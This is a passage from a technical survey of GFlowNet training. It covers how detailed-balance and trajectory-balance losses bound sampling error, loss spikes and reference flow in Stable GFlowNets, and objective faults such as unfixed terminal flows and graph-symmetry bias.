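In both cases the mistake is in the first step, but in the second case the loss appears only on the last edges. The sum along each trajectory is the same in both cases.

An error in an intermediate state flow cancels completely when the log-imbalances are summed along a trajectory. If the policies are exactly right but the network estimates $F_\theta(a)=4$ instead of 2, the edge into $a$ has a log-imbalance of −0.69 and both edges out of $a$ have 0.69. The DB loss on each edge is 0.48, even though the sampler is perfect. A high DB loss can therefore overstate the sampling error. To check this in a DB-trained model, one can take the signed log-imbalances already computed for the loss and sum them along each sampled trajectory. The sum is the trajectory's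 TB log-imbalance, so the TB bounds apply to it directly.

### Growth with length

If all we know is that no edge has a log-imbalance above $c$, the sum over $L$ edges can reach $Lc$. Theorem 3.5 of Lei and colleagues makes this substitution in the TB bound. For DB and FM, with $L$ the maximum trajectory length, it gives

$$TV(P_T,\pi)\le1-e^{-2Lc}.$$

With $c=0.05$ (a DB loss of only 0.0025 on every edge) and $L=20$, the bound is 0.86. The sharper constant from the previous section lowers the bound to $\tanh(Lc/2)$, or 0.46.

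Errors can add up that far. Suppose the two objects with target probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 each have their own route of 20 steps, with no choices after the first. The estimated flow shrinks by about 5% at every step towards the rarer object and grows by about 5% at every step towards the other, so each edge has a log-imbalance of 0.05 or −0.05. If $F_\theta(s_0)=Z$, the flow that leaves $s_0$ towards the rarer object is $e$ times its reward, and the sampler returns the two objects with their probabilities swapped. Its total variation distance (TV) from the target is 0.46, which exactly equals the sharper bound.

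At this length, the published bound guarantees a TV of at most 0.05 if the DB loss stays below 0.0000016 on every edge, and the sharper bound guarantees it if the loss stays below 0.000025. Both limits are 400 times stricter than those for a TB loss, because the error allowed on each edge is 20 times smaller and the loss is the square of that error ($20^2=400$).

Such a pile-up requires errors of one sign along some trajectories and of the other sign along the rest. If the signs were independent from edge to edge, the sum would typically grow only as $c\sqrt L$, which is about 0.22 for $c=0.05$ and $L=20$. Treating the sum as roughly normal, the author estimates the resulting TV between $P_F$ and $Q$ in the last column of this table, which again uses $c=0.05$:

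| Length $L$ | $1-e^{-2Lc}$ | $\tanh(Lc/2)$ | TV with independent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The last column is not a guarantee, because it assumes that errors at different steps are independent. This is doubtful, since one network produces the probabilities for every step and may well repeat its mistakes. For example, a molecule sampler might give one fragment slightly too much probability whenever that fragment is available. A 5% excess at each of 20 steps compounds to a factor of 2.7.

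A log-imbalance of 0.05 on every edge of the graph is harmless if all trajectories have the same length, because the errors then add up to the same constant for every trajectory, and normalization removes it. If lengths range from 5 to 20, the same bias makes the sampler over-produce the longest trajectories relative to the shortest by a factor of $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1. Sampled trajectories can show whether errors on different edges are related. If they are unrelated, the variance of the summed errors should be close to the sum of the variances at each step, and a much larger variance means that the errors reinforce each other.

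### Which edges count

The average-loss theorem of Hu and colleagues uses the identity in a different way. Let $\nu_F(e)$ be the probability that a trajectory from the sampler uses edge $e$, and $\nu_B(e)$ the probability that a trajectory from $Q$ does. Substituting the sum into the symmetric KL between $P_F$ and $Q$ and collecting the terms for each edge gives

$$J(P_F,Q)=\sum_e\left(\nu_F(e)-\nu_B(e)\right)h(e).$$

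Each edge's log-imbalance is therefore weighted by the difference between its forward and backward visit frequencies. In the example, the sampler uses $s_0\to a$ with probability 0.6 and $Q$ with probability 0.5, so its weight is 0.1. The weight is −0.1 for $s_0\to b$ and either 0.05 or −0.05 for each of the last four edges. With the state flows from the first column of the table, the sum is $0.1\times0.182+0.1\times0.223=0.041$. With those from the second column, the same total comes from four edges. An edge that both distributions use equally often adds nothing, however large its imbalance, which is why the sampler with perfect policies and a wrong $F_\theta(a)$ has a symmetric KL of zero.

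The rest of the proof is the same as for TB, except that the mass factor becomes the sum of $|\nu_F(e)-\nu_B(e)|$ over all edges. This sum can be as large as the two expected trajectory lengths added together. For trajectories of 20 steps, it can reach 40, compared with 2 for TB.

As with TB, Pinsker's inequality removes this factor (the author's own calculation). The disagreement on one trajectory enters the sum at most $L$ times, once per edge, so the mass factor is at most $L$ times its TB value. With $\mathcal L$ the expected DB loss, including the factor 1/2, and $C$ the coverage ratio for edges, it follows that

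$$J(P_T,\pi)\le2L^2C\mathcal L,\qquad TV(P_T,\pi)\le L\sqrt{\frac{C\mathcal L}{2}}.$$

In the graph with two 20-step routes, $\mathcal L$ is 0.00125. If training draws all 40 edges equally often, $C$ is 1 and the bound on TV is 0.50, close to the true value of 0.46. A bound based on an average over edges depends on trajectory length as strongly as one based on a maximum.

### Excess flow in a balanced network

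One can also start from a perfect network, damage it in one place and compute the resulting error. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, do this first for a regular tree in which every state has $g$ children, every path has $h$ steps and all rewards are equal. They raise the flow at the root $s_0$ from $F$ to $F+\delta$ and send the whole excess to one child. Below that child the excess may spread in any way that conserves flow. Their Remark 1 states that

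$$\left(1-\frac1g\right)\frac{\delta}{F+\delta}\ \le\ TV(P_T,\pi)\ \le\ \left(1-\frac1{g^h}\right)\frac{\delta}{F+\delta}.$$

The lower value occurs when the excess spreads evenly over all leaves below the child, and the upper value occurs when it all goes to a single leaf.

Theorem 1 extends this to any acyclic graph and any positive reward. The excess $\delta$ now passes from some state to one of its children $s^*$, and $D$ is the set of terminal states reachable from $s^*$. Then

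$$\frac{\delta}{F+\delta}\Bigl(1-\sum_{x\in D}\pi(x)\Bigr)\ \le\ TV(P_T,\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{F+\delta}\Bigl(1-\min_{x\in D}\pi(x)\Bigr).$$

For a short proof, we write the damaged sampler as a mixture. Let $\beta(x)$ be the share of the excess that ends in $x$. Object $x$ receives its old flow $F\pi(x)$ plus $\delta\beta(x)$, out of a total of $F+\delta$. So the sampler draws from the target $\pi$ with probability $F/(F+\delta)$ and from $\beta$ with probability $\delta/(F+\delta)$. Its TV distance from $\pi$ is therefore $\delta/(F+\delta)$ times the TV distance between $\beta$ and $\pi$.

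Since $\beta$ gives nothing to objects outside $D$, TV is at least their total probability, which is the lower bound. For the upper bound, da Silva and colleagues use the fact that TV is convex in $\beta$, so it is largest when all the excess goes to a single object, the rarest one in $D$.

In the four-trajectory graph, suppose one extra unit of flow goes from $s_0$ to $a$. Then $F=4$, $\delta=1$ and the first factor is 0.2. The objects below $a$ are $x_1$ and $x_2$, with target probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, so the lower and upper bounds on TV are $0.2\times0.25=0.05$ and $0.2\times0.75=0.15$. If $a$ passes half of the extra unit to each, the flows into $x_1,x_2,x_3$ are 1.5, 2.5 and 1 out of 5, and the sampler's probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. This is the perturbed sampler used earlier, and its TV of 0.05 equals the lower bound. If $a$ instead passes the whole extra unit to $x_1$, the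 probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the TV is 0.15, which equals the upper bound.

da Silva and colleagues conclude that imbalances near the root may do more harm than imbalances near the leaves. This needs some care, because for a fixed amount of excess flow the theorem does not really say so. In the regular tree, the upper bound is the same wherever the excess enters, since all leaves are equally likely. The lower bound is actually smaller near the root, where more objects can share the excess.

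The conclusion does hold for a fixed relative error, because edges near the root carry more flow. For example, in a binary tree with 10 levels and 1,024 leaves of reward 1, each edge from the root should carry 512 units. If one of these edges carries 10% too much, the excess is 51.2 units and the TV is between 0.024 and 0.048. If the same relative error is on an edge into a leaf instead, the excess is 0.1 units and the TV is about 0.0001.

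There are also far more edges near the leaves. Suppose every state at one level of that tree sends 10% too much to one child and 10% too little to the other. Each leaf's probability is then 10% too high or 10% too low, and the TV is 0.05 regardless of the level. The sum along a trajectory weights all its edges equally, and an edge near the root matters more only because more trajectories pass through it. Training on sampled trajectories already visits such an edge proportionally more often.

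Theorem 1 cannot turn a training loss into an error bound. Hu and colleagues point out that it covers one specified perturbation of a previously balanced network, not an arbitrary loss value. A real network is out of balance in many places, with too much flow in some and too little in others, and the effects do not simply add. For example, if each state splits its excess evenly, an extra unit of flow from $s_0$ to $a$ causes a TV of 0.05, and so does an extra unit from $s_0$ to $b$. With both, the flows into the three objects are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, and the sampler is exactly right. Training logs also do not include $\delta$ or the target probability below a state, and da Silva and colleagues say that computing these quantities exactly is infeasible for most problems.

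### Weighting the DB loss

The same paper uses the analysis to change the training loss. Standard DB averages the squared log-imbalances of all edges on a trajectory with equal weight. Weighted DB uses a weighted average over the trajectory, where the weight of the edge $s\to s'$ is 1 divided by the number of terminal states reachable from $s'$. Any positive weights leave the zero-loss solution unchanged, so the choice affects only how training reaches it.

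This scheme gives the least weight to the edges near the root, even though errors there are supposed to do the most harm. da Silva and colleagues call the scheme heuristic and took the idea from work on diffusion models, where the weights keep any one term from dominating the loss. In two of their tasks, the first steps of a trajectory dominated the DB loss early in training. The reward enters the loss only at the end of a trajectory, so a heavier weight there makes the network fit the reward first.

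They compared weighted DB with DB, TB and subtrajectory balance, a loss on partial trajectories, in four tasks:

| Task | Objects | Weighted DB against standard DB |
|---|---|---|
| Sets | 16 elements out of 32 | Faster fall in TV |
| Phylogenetics | Evolutionary trees for 7 species | Faster fall in TV |
| Sequences | Up to 12 symbols from an alphabet of 4 | About equal |
| Hypergrid | Cells of a 12-by-12 grid | About equal |

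The two gains came in the tasks where the first steps had dominated the loss. Sequences and grid paths vary in length, and most were short early in training. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that the edges of these short trajectories had such similar weights that weighting made little difference. In a further test on sets and sequences, dividing by the square root of the number of reachable objects worked about as well as dividing by the number. Multiplying by the number, which favors edges near the root, slowed training considerably.

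Lei and colleagues later used weighted DB as a baseline for their own method and got a very different result on larger grids. These grids have four dimensions with 16 or 32 positions in each, and high rewards lie in 16 separate regions near the corners. They report the $L_1$ error, which is twice the TV, from 100,000 samples and average it over five random seeds. In a second task, designing RNA sequences of length 14, they count how many of 8,967 high-reward sequences each method finds.

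| Method | $L_1$ error, 16 positions | $L_1$ error, 32 positions | RNA modes found in training | RNA modes in final samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB | 0.277 | 0.674 | 1,990 | 499 |
| Weighted DB | 1.883 | 1.926 | 2,505 | 524 |
| TB | 1.420 | 1.875 | 3,206 | 592 |

On the smaller of these grids, weighted DB has an error of 1.88 and plain DB has an error of 0.28. The standard deviation of the weighted DB error over the five seeds rounds to 0.000, so the high error isn't due to one unlucky run. The reward function implies that a sampler that reproduced one of the 16 regions perfectly and never entered the others would also score 1.88, so weighted DB seems to have found one region and stayed there. Plain DB is closer to perfect than 0.28 suggests, because even a perfect sampler would score about 0.2 from the noise of 100,000 samples.

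The size of the grids probably explains much of the conflict. The 12-by-12 grid has 144 cells, and da Silva and colleagues trained on a million trajectories, or about 7,000 per cell. At that rate, training reaches every region whichever loss is used. The grid with 32 positions has about a million cells, and Lei and colleagues trained on 960,000 trajectories, fewer than one per cell. There the sampler has to discover distant regions before it settles on the nearest one.

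Lei and colleagues attribute plain DB's success on these grids to its slow learning, which leaves more time for exploration. They also find that weighting makes DB learn faster. The faster learning seems to have helped on the RNA task, where they added random exploration and replayed high-reward samples, although the lead in the final samples is well within the spread between seeds. On the grids, it may just have made DB collapse sooner.

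The weights may also be part of the cause. On the four-dimensional grid with 16 positions per dimension, any state near the start can lead to tens of thousands of cells, but the step that ends a trajectory leads to only one. If that step gets a weight of 1, it carries more than 99.9% of the total weight on every trajectory that stops in the region around the start. The loss then barely constrains the early steps, which determine how often the sampler leaves for another region.

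This can't be the full explanation, because the weights in the set task are even more uneven: the last step has 94% of the total weight, and the first step's weight is 300 million times smaller. But rewards vary much less between sets than between grid cells, so a sampler with poor early steps is still fairly close to the target distribution. Neither paper separates these causes. Running weighted DB on the large grids with enough exploration to reach all 16 regions would show whether the weights alone cause the poor results.

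The weighted loss is a poor guide to the accuracy of a sampler trained this way. In the set task, a log-imbalance of 10 on the first step, which means a flow wrong by a factor of 22,000, would add less than a millionth to the loss. The bounds require the unweighted log-imbalances, recomputed from the trained network.

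## Telling a loss spike from a wrong sampler

During training, the loss of a GFlowNet can jump by a factor of a hundred from one batch to the next. The sampler may be missing a large part of the target, or it may be nearly perfect but give too little probability to one object in the new batch. The bounds from the last two sections can't distinguish these cases, because they guarantee a small error when the loss is small but are vacuous when it is large.

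### One new mode in a large tree

Lei and colleagues construct an example in which the loss is huge but the error is tiny. They use a tree in which every state has three children and every path has 10 steps, so there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ leaves. One leaf has a reward of one millionth, all others have a reward of 1, and a GFlowNet samples this target exactly. The reward of the small leaf then rises to 1. This imitates a common situation in training, where a sampler has learned every mode (a high-reward object or cluster of objects) except one.

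The sampler should now return that leaf with probability 1/59,049 but almost never does, so its TV from the target is only about 0.000017. But the trajectory into the leaf has a log-imbalance of $\log 10^{-6}\approx-13.8$, which gives it a TB loss of about 191, while every other trajectory has a loss of zero. As the leaf's learned flow approaches zero, this loss grows without limit, while TV stays below 1/59,049.

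In a batch of 32, this trajectory would raise the mean loss from 0 to 6. But even if the sampler takes a random step 5% of the time, only about one trajectory in 1.7 million reaches the leaf. The logged loss could stay at zero for tens of thousands of batches and then spike, without any change in the sampler.

Suppose instead that the network gives every leaf below one of the root's three children a millionth of its correct flow. Each trajectory into that part of the tree again has a loss of 191, so a batch containing one has the same spike. But this sampler misses a third of the target, and its TV is 0.33.

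### Total mass and worst ratio

Two propositions extend the example to any graph. Suppose a GFlowNet exactly fits an old reward with total $Z_{old}$, and some objects then gain extra reward $R'(x)\ge0$, which adds up to $A$. Let $Z_{sub}$ be the old reward of the objects that gained. Proposition 3.3 of Lei and colleagues states that

$$\left(1-\frac{Z_{sub}}{Z_{old}}\right)\frac{A}{Z_{old}+A}\ \le\ TV(P_T,\pi)\ \le\ \frac{A}{Z_{old}+A}.$$

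The reasoning is the same as for excess flow in a balanced network, except that the excess is in the target. The new target is a mixture of the old target and the distribution of the added reward, which has weight $A/(Z_{old}+A)$.

Proposition 3.4 gives the largest loss on any state, edge or trajectory:

$$\left(\log\min_x\frac{R_{old}(x)}{R_{old}(x)+R'(x)}\right)^2.$$

TV therefore depends on the total reward that the sampler has not yet learned, and the largest loss depends on the single object whose reward grew by the largest factor. If all objects have equal rewards and half of them double, TV is 1/6 and the largest loss is 0.48. TV is then about 10,000 times as large as in the tree with one new mode, while the largest loss is 400 times smaller.

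An average over many trajectories ranks the two samplers correctly. Over trajectories drawn from the target, the mean squared log-imbalance is 0.003 for the one new mode and 0.32 for the doubled half.

### Spikes in real training runs

Lei and colleagues measure spikes by dividing the largest TB loss in a batch by the sum of the others. If all 32 losses in a batch are equal, this ratio is about 0.03. A ratio of 1 means that one trajectory accounts for half the total. They tracked the ratio for TB, DB and FM with one random seed per setting, and it was generally higher on harder tasks.

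The hardest grid, with 32 positions per dimension, was an exception. TB and FM trained more smoothly there than on the four-dimensional grid with 16 positions per dimension, which had the largest spikes, coinciding with large swings in the smoothed loss. Samples from these runs explain the difference. On the smaller grid, the samplers kept finding new high-reward regions, and the ratio can jump when a sampler that already fits one region first reaches another. On the larger grid, TB and FM typically stayed in one region. Their $L_1$ error there was 1.875, the score of a sampler that never leaves one region, so the samplers were badly wrong despite their smooth loss curves.

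Long runs on the RNA task showed the same pattern. TB's loss kept falling while TB found fewer and fewer new modes. The method of Lei and colleagues had a higher loss throughout but kept finding new modes.

Spikes can also come from $Z_\theta$, the learned estimate of the normalizing constant. *GFlowRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to match a reward distribution, examines FlowRL, an earlier method that learns a normalizing constant for each prompt. The size of FlowRL's gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 training steps, which the paper attributes to poor estimates of this constant. An error in the estimate does not itself change the samples, but the resulting gradients can damage the policy.

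### Checking what a spike means

The sign of the log-imbalance is useful here, but squaring removes it. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* explains that a negative value means the sampler gives a trajectory too little probability relative to the current balance equation, and a positive value means too much.

The sampler's own output shows how much positive spikes matter. If $Z_\theta$ is accurate and 2% of a large sample has log-imbalances above 5, nearly all of that 2% is excess probability. Negative spikes are harder to judge because the sampler rarely generates those trajectories. A single trajectory accounts for a shortfall of at most its own target probability, roughly $R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)/Z_\theta$, so the total shortfall depends on whether neighboring trajectories have the same problem.

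One way to tell a loss spike from a wrong sampler is to walk back a few steps from the object, build forward again with random choices, and compute the log-imbalances of the resulting objects. The neighboring leaves are in balance in the tree with one new mode, but are all at −13.8 in the tree with a neglected third. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar search during training. It trains a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, to find objects on which the main sampler has a high loss, and gives 20 times as much weight to objects that the main sampler under-produces.

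It is also worth saving the trajectory that caused a spike and evaluating it again later. The loss may have fallen only because that trajectory has not been sampled again.

### Adding the same flow to both sides

Lei and colleagues' remedy for spikes is reference flow. Write $a=Z_\theta P_F(\tau)$ and $b=R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)$ for the two sides of the TB equation. Reference flow adds the same amount $\delta(\tau)\ge 0$ to both, so that the loss becomes

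$$L_{aug}(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{a+\delta(\tau)}{b+\delta(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

The loss is still zero exactly when $a=b$. To keep it at or below $c^2$, trajectories whose log-imbalance is already within $c$ need no reference flow. For all others, the smallest sufficient amount is

$$\delta(\tau)=\frac{\max(a,b)-e^c\min(a,b)}{e^c-1}.$$

For the new leaf in the tree, $a$ is one millionth and $b$ is 1. With $c=1$, the formula gives $\delta=0.582$. Adding $\delta$ to both sides gives 0.582 and 1.582. Their ratio is $e$, so the loss falls from 191 to 1.

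Theorem 3.10 gives the cost in accuracy. With $\Delta$ the sum of $\delta(\tau)$ over all trajectories,

$$TV(P_T,\pi)\le\left(1-e^{-2c}\right)\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{Z}\right).$$

The first factor is the worst-case bound for a TB loss of at most $c^2$, and the second grows with the amount of reference flow. A smaller $c$ lowers the first factor but requires more reference flow. In the tree:

| Cap $c$ | Reference flow $\Delta$ | $\Delta/Z$ | Bound on TV |
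|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.00001 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.0017 | 0.0198 |
| close to 0 | grows as $1/c$ | grows as $1/c$ | 0.000034 |

The last bound is only twice the true TV. Anyone evaluating a finished sampler can choose $c$ freely, because $\delta$ is then used only in the calculation, not in training. As $c$ shrinks, the bound approaches $2\sum_\tau|a-b|/Z$. This sum measures the amount of missing or excess flow rather than the ratio between flows, so one extreme ratio on a rare object no longer makes the bound useless.

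The published proof treats $Z_\theta$ as equal to $Z$ at one step. The author's own calculation avoids this and gives a better constant:

$$TV(P_T,\pi)\le\left(1-e^{-c}\right)\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{Z}\right).$$

If $Z_\theta\le Z$, the TV between trajectory distributions is at most $\sum_\tau\max(b-a,0)/Z$. Wherever $b>a$, the cap implies $b-a\le(1-e^{-c})(b+\delta)$, and the terms $b+\delta$ add up to at most $Z+\Delta$. If $Z_\theta>Z$, the same argument works with $a$ and $b$ swapped and $Z_\theta$ in the denominator. In the tree, this bound approaches the true TV of 0.000017.

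The small constant in the founding paper's loss acts as a fixed reference flow. Lei and colleagues warn that such a constant can make the guarantee vacuous even if it is no larger than the smallest reward. For example, if every object has the same reward and a million construction paths, adding that reward to every path makes $\Delta/Z$ one million.

### What the cap does to learning

Lei and colleagues build on this idea in their training algorithm, Stable GFlowNets. It computes $\delta$ separately for each trajectory and adapts the cap $c$ to the current losses. After each batch, the new $c$ is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the largest absolute log-imbalance in the batch. Half of each batch comes from the sampler and half from walking back from known objects.

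Adapting the cap is essential because reference flow nearly eliminates the gradient from a missing mode. When 0.582 is added to a flow of one millionth, doubling that flow hardly changes the sum. With $\delta$ held constant in the gradient step and $c=1$, the gradient for the new leaf is about eight million times smaller than without reference flow. For the opposite error, a flow of 1 where the reward is one millionth, the gradient is only 22 times smaller.

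The network therefore can't learn the missing leaf until the leaf has raised $c$. If the leaf appears in every batch, the gradient recovers to about a third of its original size after 50 batches, whereas an isolated outlier has almost no effect.

This would explain a result in the paper's appendix. Updating $c$ with the mean log-imbalance of the batch worked about as well as using the largest. Using the median gave $L_1$ errors of 1.885 and 1.875 on the two grids, so the sampler had again collapsed into one region. Such a sampler generates 16 of the 32 trajectories in a batch, all in the region it already fits, and on average one of the other 16 also lies there. That is more than half the batch, so the median is small, $c$ stays low, and the other 15 regions never produce a useful gradient.

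Losses that compare raw flows instead of their logarithms have a similar weakness. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) shows that the gradient of these losses almost vanishes when a flow is too small. In the paper's experiments, samplers trained with them matched the reward less accurately.

### Stable GFlowNets against other methods

Lei and colleagues compared their algorithm with earlier methods on the two large grids and the RNA task. The weighted DB results in the previous section come from the same comparison. This table adds the other methods and the standard deviations over the five seeds.

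| Method | $L_1$ error, 16 positions | $L_1$ error, 32 positions | RNA modes found in training | RNA modes in final samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable GFlowNets | 0.276 ± 0.002 | 0.663 ± 0.001 | 3,483 ± 53 | 704 ± 39 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.270 ± 0.002 | 0.682 ± 0.001 | 3,357 ± 136 | 620 ± 17 |
| DB | 0.277 ± 0.004 | 0.674 ± 0.002 | 1,990 ± 55 | 499 ± 43 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 0.295 ± 0.002 | 0.747 ± 0.018 | 5,397 ± 704 | 605 ± 68 |
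| TB | 1.420 ± 0.172 | 1.875 ± 0.000 | 3,206 ± 555 | 592 ± 41 |
| FM | 0.847 ± 0.483 | 1.875 ± 0.000 | 2,807 ± 442 | 554 ± 50 |

On the smaller grid, subtrajectory balance is slightly better than Stable GFlowNets, and DB ties with Stable GFlowNets. On the larger grid, Stable GFlowNets leads DB by 0.011. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.62 there because of the noise in 100,000 samples, so neither method can improve much.

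Stable GFlowNets also had better training data on the grids. Lei and colleagues drew half of each batch by walking back from exact samples of the target, which they could do only because they could enumerate these grids. These trajectories leave no region undiscovered, so the large lead over TB is weak evidence about the effect of reference flow itself.

The RNA result is stronger. The final samples contain 704 modes, compared with 620 for the best baseline, a gap much larger than the spread between seeds. The algorithm walked back from a buffer of the 10,000 best sequences. Lei and colleagues argue that these backward walks add no new sequences, so the gain shows the value of stable training. But revisiting good sequences may also help the network retain them, and the baselines replayed a buffer of only 1,000. Training plain TB with the same half-batches would separate the effect of revisiting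 from that of stable training. Lei and colleagues also claim that their algorithm has the smallest variance across seeds, but subtrajectory balance varies less than half as much in the last column.

Adaptive Teacher found by far the most modes during training, but fewer of them appeared in its final samples. In a longer run that combined the two methods, the sampler found 8,858 of the 8,967 modes during training.

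### Why clipping gives no bound

All the methods in the table also used clipping, a simpler and more common remedy. Lei and colleagues clipped the size of the gradient to 10 and the network's raw scores for each step to between −50 and 50, the same settings as in *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023). They found that gradient clipping consistently improved the baselines, so the RNA gain is in addition to the gain from clipping.

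Clipping does not give a guarantee, however. Clipping the gradient limits the size of an update but not the log-imbalance that caused it. It also shrinks the contribution of every trajectory in the batch, not only the outlier's. Even with the limits on the scores, two step probabilities can differ by a factor of $e^{100}$. Clipping the loss hides the size of the error. With a limit of 25, log-imbalances of 5 and 500 are both logged as a loss of 25. Reference flow also caps the loss, but $\delta(\tau)$ records how much flow the cap required, and the TV bound in Theorem 3.10 requires the sum of these amounts.

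## Ruling out errors that more training cannot remove

The bounds so far all shrink as the loss falls, but longer training does not fix an inaccurate sampler if the loss is zero at the wrong distribution or if the policy network cannot represent the right one. It may also achieve nothing once the gradient has vanished. The objective is the first thing to check, because a fault in it does not show in the loss curve and reading the code is often enough to find it.

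### Terminal flows that the reward does not fix

An ordinary GFlowNet gets information about the reward only at the end of a trajectory. Forward-looking GFlowNets, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, provide some of it earlier, through an energy $E(s)$ that the modeller also defines for partly built objects. The energy of a finished object is $-\log R(x)$, and that of the initial state is 0. The network learns only a residual flow $\tilde F$, and the full flow is $F(s)=e^{-E(s)}\tilde F(s)$. In a learned-energy variant, which Jang and colleagues proposed in 2024, a second network learns how much each step adds to the energy. With the full flow inserted, the detailed balance (DB) loss becomes

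$$\left(\log\frac{\tilde F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)}{\tilde F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s')}+E(s')-E(s)\right)^2.$$

At a finished object the full flow must equal the reward, so $\tilde F(x)$ must be exactly 1. If the code lets the network choose $\tilde F(x)$ instead, zero loss on every edge no longer gives the target. Proposition 1 of da Silva and colleagues states that the sampler then satisfies

$$P_T(x)\propto R(x)\,\tilde F(x).$$

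To prove this, multiply the zero-loss conditions for all edges of a trajectory. The residual flows in between cancel, the energy differences add up to $-\log R(x)$, and what remains is

$$P_F(\tau)=\frac{R(x)\,\tilde F(x)}{\tilde F(s_0)}\,P_B(\tau\mid x).$$

Summing over all trajectories into $x$ removes the backward probabilities, which add up to 1.

The loss does not determine $\tilde F(x)$, so any positive values are possible. On the four-trajectory graph with rewards 1, 2 and 1, suppose the network learns $\tilde F(x_1)=5$ and a value of 1 for the other two objects. The sampler then behaves as if the rewards were 5, 2 and 1. It returns $x_1$ with probability 5/8 instead of 1/4, and its total variation distance (TV) from the target is 0.375, even though the loss is zero.

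Recomputing the trajectory-balance (TB) log-imbalance with the true reward reveals the fault. At zero loss, the log-imbalance equals $\log\tilde F(x)$ plus a constant. In the example, it is 1.61 higher for $x_1$ than for the other objects, and this spread gives a bound of 0.38, just above the true TV.

Da Silva and colleagues suspect that some experiments in both original papers had this fault. The learned-energy paper's main author told them by email that his code for the set-generation task did not fix the terminal flows. He had taken the base code from Pan and colleagues, and he said his other experiments were correct. When da Silva and colleagues trained the faulty variants, they found that the variants looked better than a TB sampler on common measures, such as the number of high-reward objects found, but sampled from the wrong distribution. Results also varied widely between runs, since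 each run can end with a different $\tilde F$. If runs with different random seeds reach similarly low losses but give very different results, that is a reason to check how the code treats terminal flows.

### Different actions that build the same graph

A second fault of this kind affects samplers that build graphs. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of attaching a fourth node to a triangle. The new node can go on any of the three corners, and the three results are isomorphic: they differ only in how the nodes are numbered. But only one removal leads back to the triangle. Code that treats the three additions as separate transitions therefore gets the forward flow wrong by a factor of three.

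Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, worked out what this does to the finished sampler. An automorphism is a renumbering of the nodes that leaves the graph unchanged, and $|\mathrm{Aut}(G)|$ is the number of automorphisms, including the one that changes nothing. If the sampler adds nodes and edges one at a time and starts from an empty graph or a single node, full training without a correction gives

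$$P_T(G)\propto\frac{R(G)}{|\mathrm{Aut}(G)|}.$$

For example, a sampler starts with one node and adds three more, attaching each to an existing node. After two additions it always has a chain of three nodes. Attaching the last node to either end makes a chain of four, and attaching it to the middle makes a star. Both have reward 1, so the sampler should produce each half the time.

Suppose the backward policy is uniform over the nodes it can remove. A chain has two such nodes, with probability 1/2 each, and a star has three, with probability 1/3 each. The earlier steps are the same for both objects, so the TB condition requires the probability of attaching to the middle and the probability of attaching to a given end to be in the ratio 1/3 to 1/2, or 2 to 3. There are two ends, so the three actions have probabilities 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8. The sampler therefore returns the star a quarter of the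 time and the chain three quarters of the time, and its TV from the target is 0.25 even though its loss is zero. This agrees with the formula, because the chain has 2 automorphisms and the star has 6.

To fix this, Kim and colleagues multiply each reward by $|\mathrm{Aut}(G)|$ before training. In the example, the rewards become 2 for the chain and 6 for the star. The middle action is then twice as likely as each end action, so the star appears half the time. One factor at the end is enough because at each step from $G$ to $G'$, the number of equivalent forward actions divided by the number of equivalent backward actions equals $|\mathrm{Aut}(G)|/|\mathrm{Aut}(G')|$. Multiplying these ratios along a trajectory cancels every automorphism count except the last.

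Kim and colleagues tested this on a task small enough to compute every probability exactly. The sampler adds edges to six unconnected nodes to build one of 112 connected graphs, each with reward 1. Without a correction, the learned $Z_\theta$ was 26,706 instead of 112. This is almost exactly the number of connected graphs on six numbered nodes, 26,704, so the sampler had learned to treat every numbering as a separate object. As a result, it returned each graph without any symmetry about three times as often as it should have, and the complete graph about 1/240 as often. With the correction, $Z_\theta$ was 112 and the probabilities were uniform.

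The same mistake can hide the bias during evaluation. A common estimate of $P_T(x)$ averages $P_F(\tau)/P_B(\tau\mid x)$ over trajectories drawn backwards from $x$. This ratio is 1.5 for both the chain and the star, so they look equally likely and the sampler looks perfect. The value should at least raise suspicion, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing by the number of automorphisms gives the true values, 0.75 for the chain and 0.25 for the star.

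Molecules are often symmetric. According to Kim and colleagues, more than half of those in the ZINC250k dataset have at least two automorphisms, and 18% have at least four. Samplers that assemble molecules from ready-made fragments have a further bias in the opposite direction, because a symmetric fragment offers several equivalent places to attach the next piece. For fragments $C_1,\dots,C_k$, the corrected reward is

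$$\frac{|\mathrm{Aut}(G)|\,R(G)}{\prod_i|\mathrm{Aut}(C_i)|}.$$

In 5,000 sampled molecules, the uncorrected sampler used the cyclohexane ring 5,220 times and the corrected one 1,042 times.

Graphs whose nodes all have different names, such as causal graphs over named variables, need no correction, because their only automorphism is the identity.

Where a correction is necessary, it takes little compute. Kim and colleagues counted automorphisms with standard software and noticed no significant delay. Under DB, however, training converged more slowly when they scaled only the final reward than when they made corrections at every step. Ma and colleagues had earlier proposed adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions at each step, which requires many isomorphism tests. To avoid these tests, they used numerical signatures of graphs, and the signature they chose misjudged only 38 of about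 2.5 million graph-action pairs. To save compute in their training runs, they used a version that compares nodes and edges of the current graph, which misses some equivalent actions.

### Actions that the network cannot tell apart

With a correct objective, the next thing to check is whether the policy network can represent a balanced solution. Many samplers of graphs use a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbors. Da Silva and colleagues describe the limits of such networks with the first-order Weisfeiler–Lehman test, or 1-WL, a procedure for comparing two graphs:

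1. Every node gets a color that encodes its features. Without features, all nodes get the same color.
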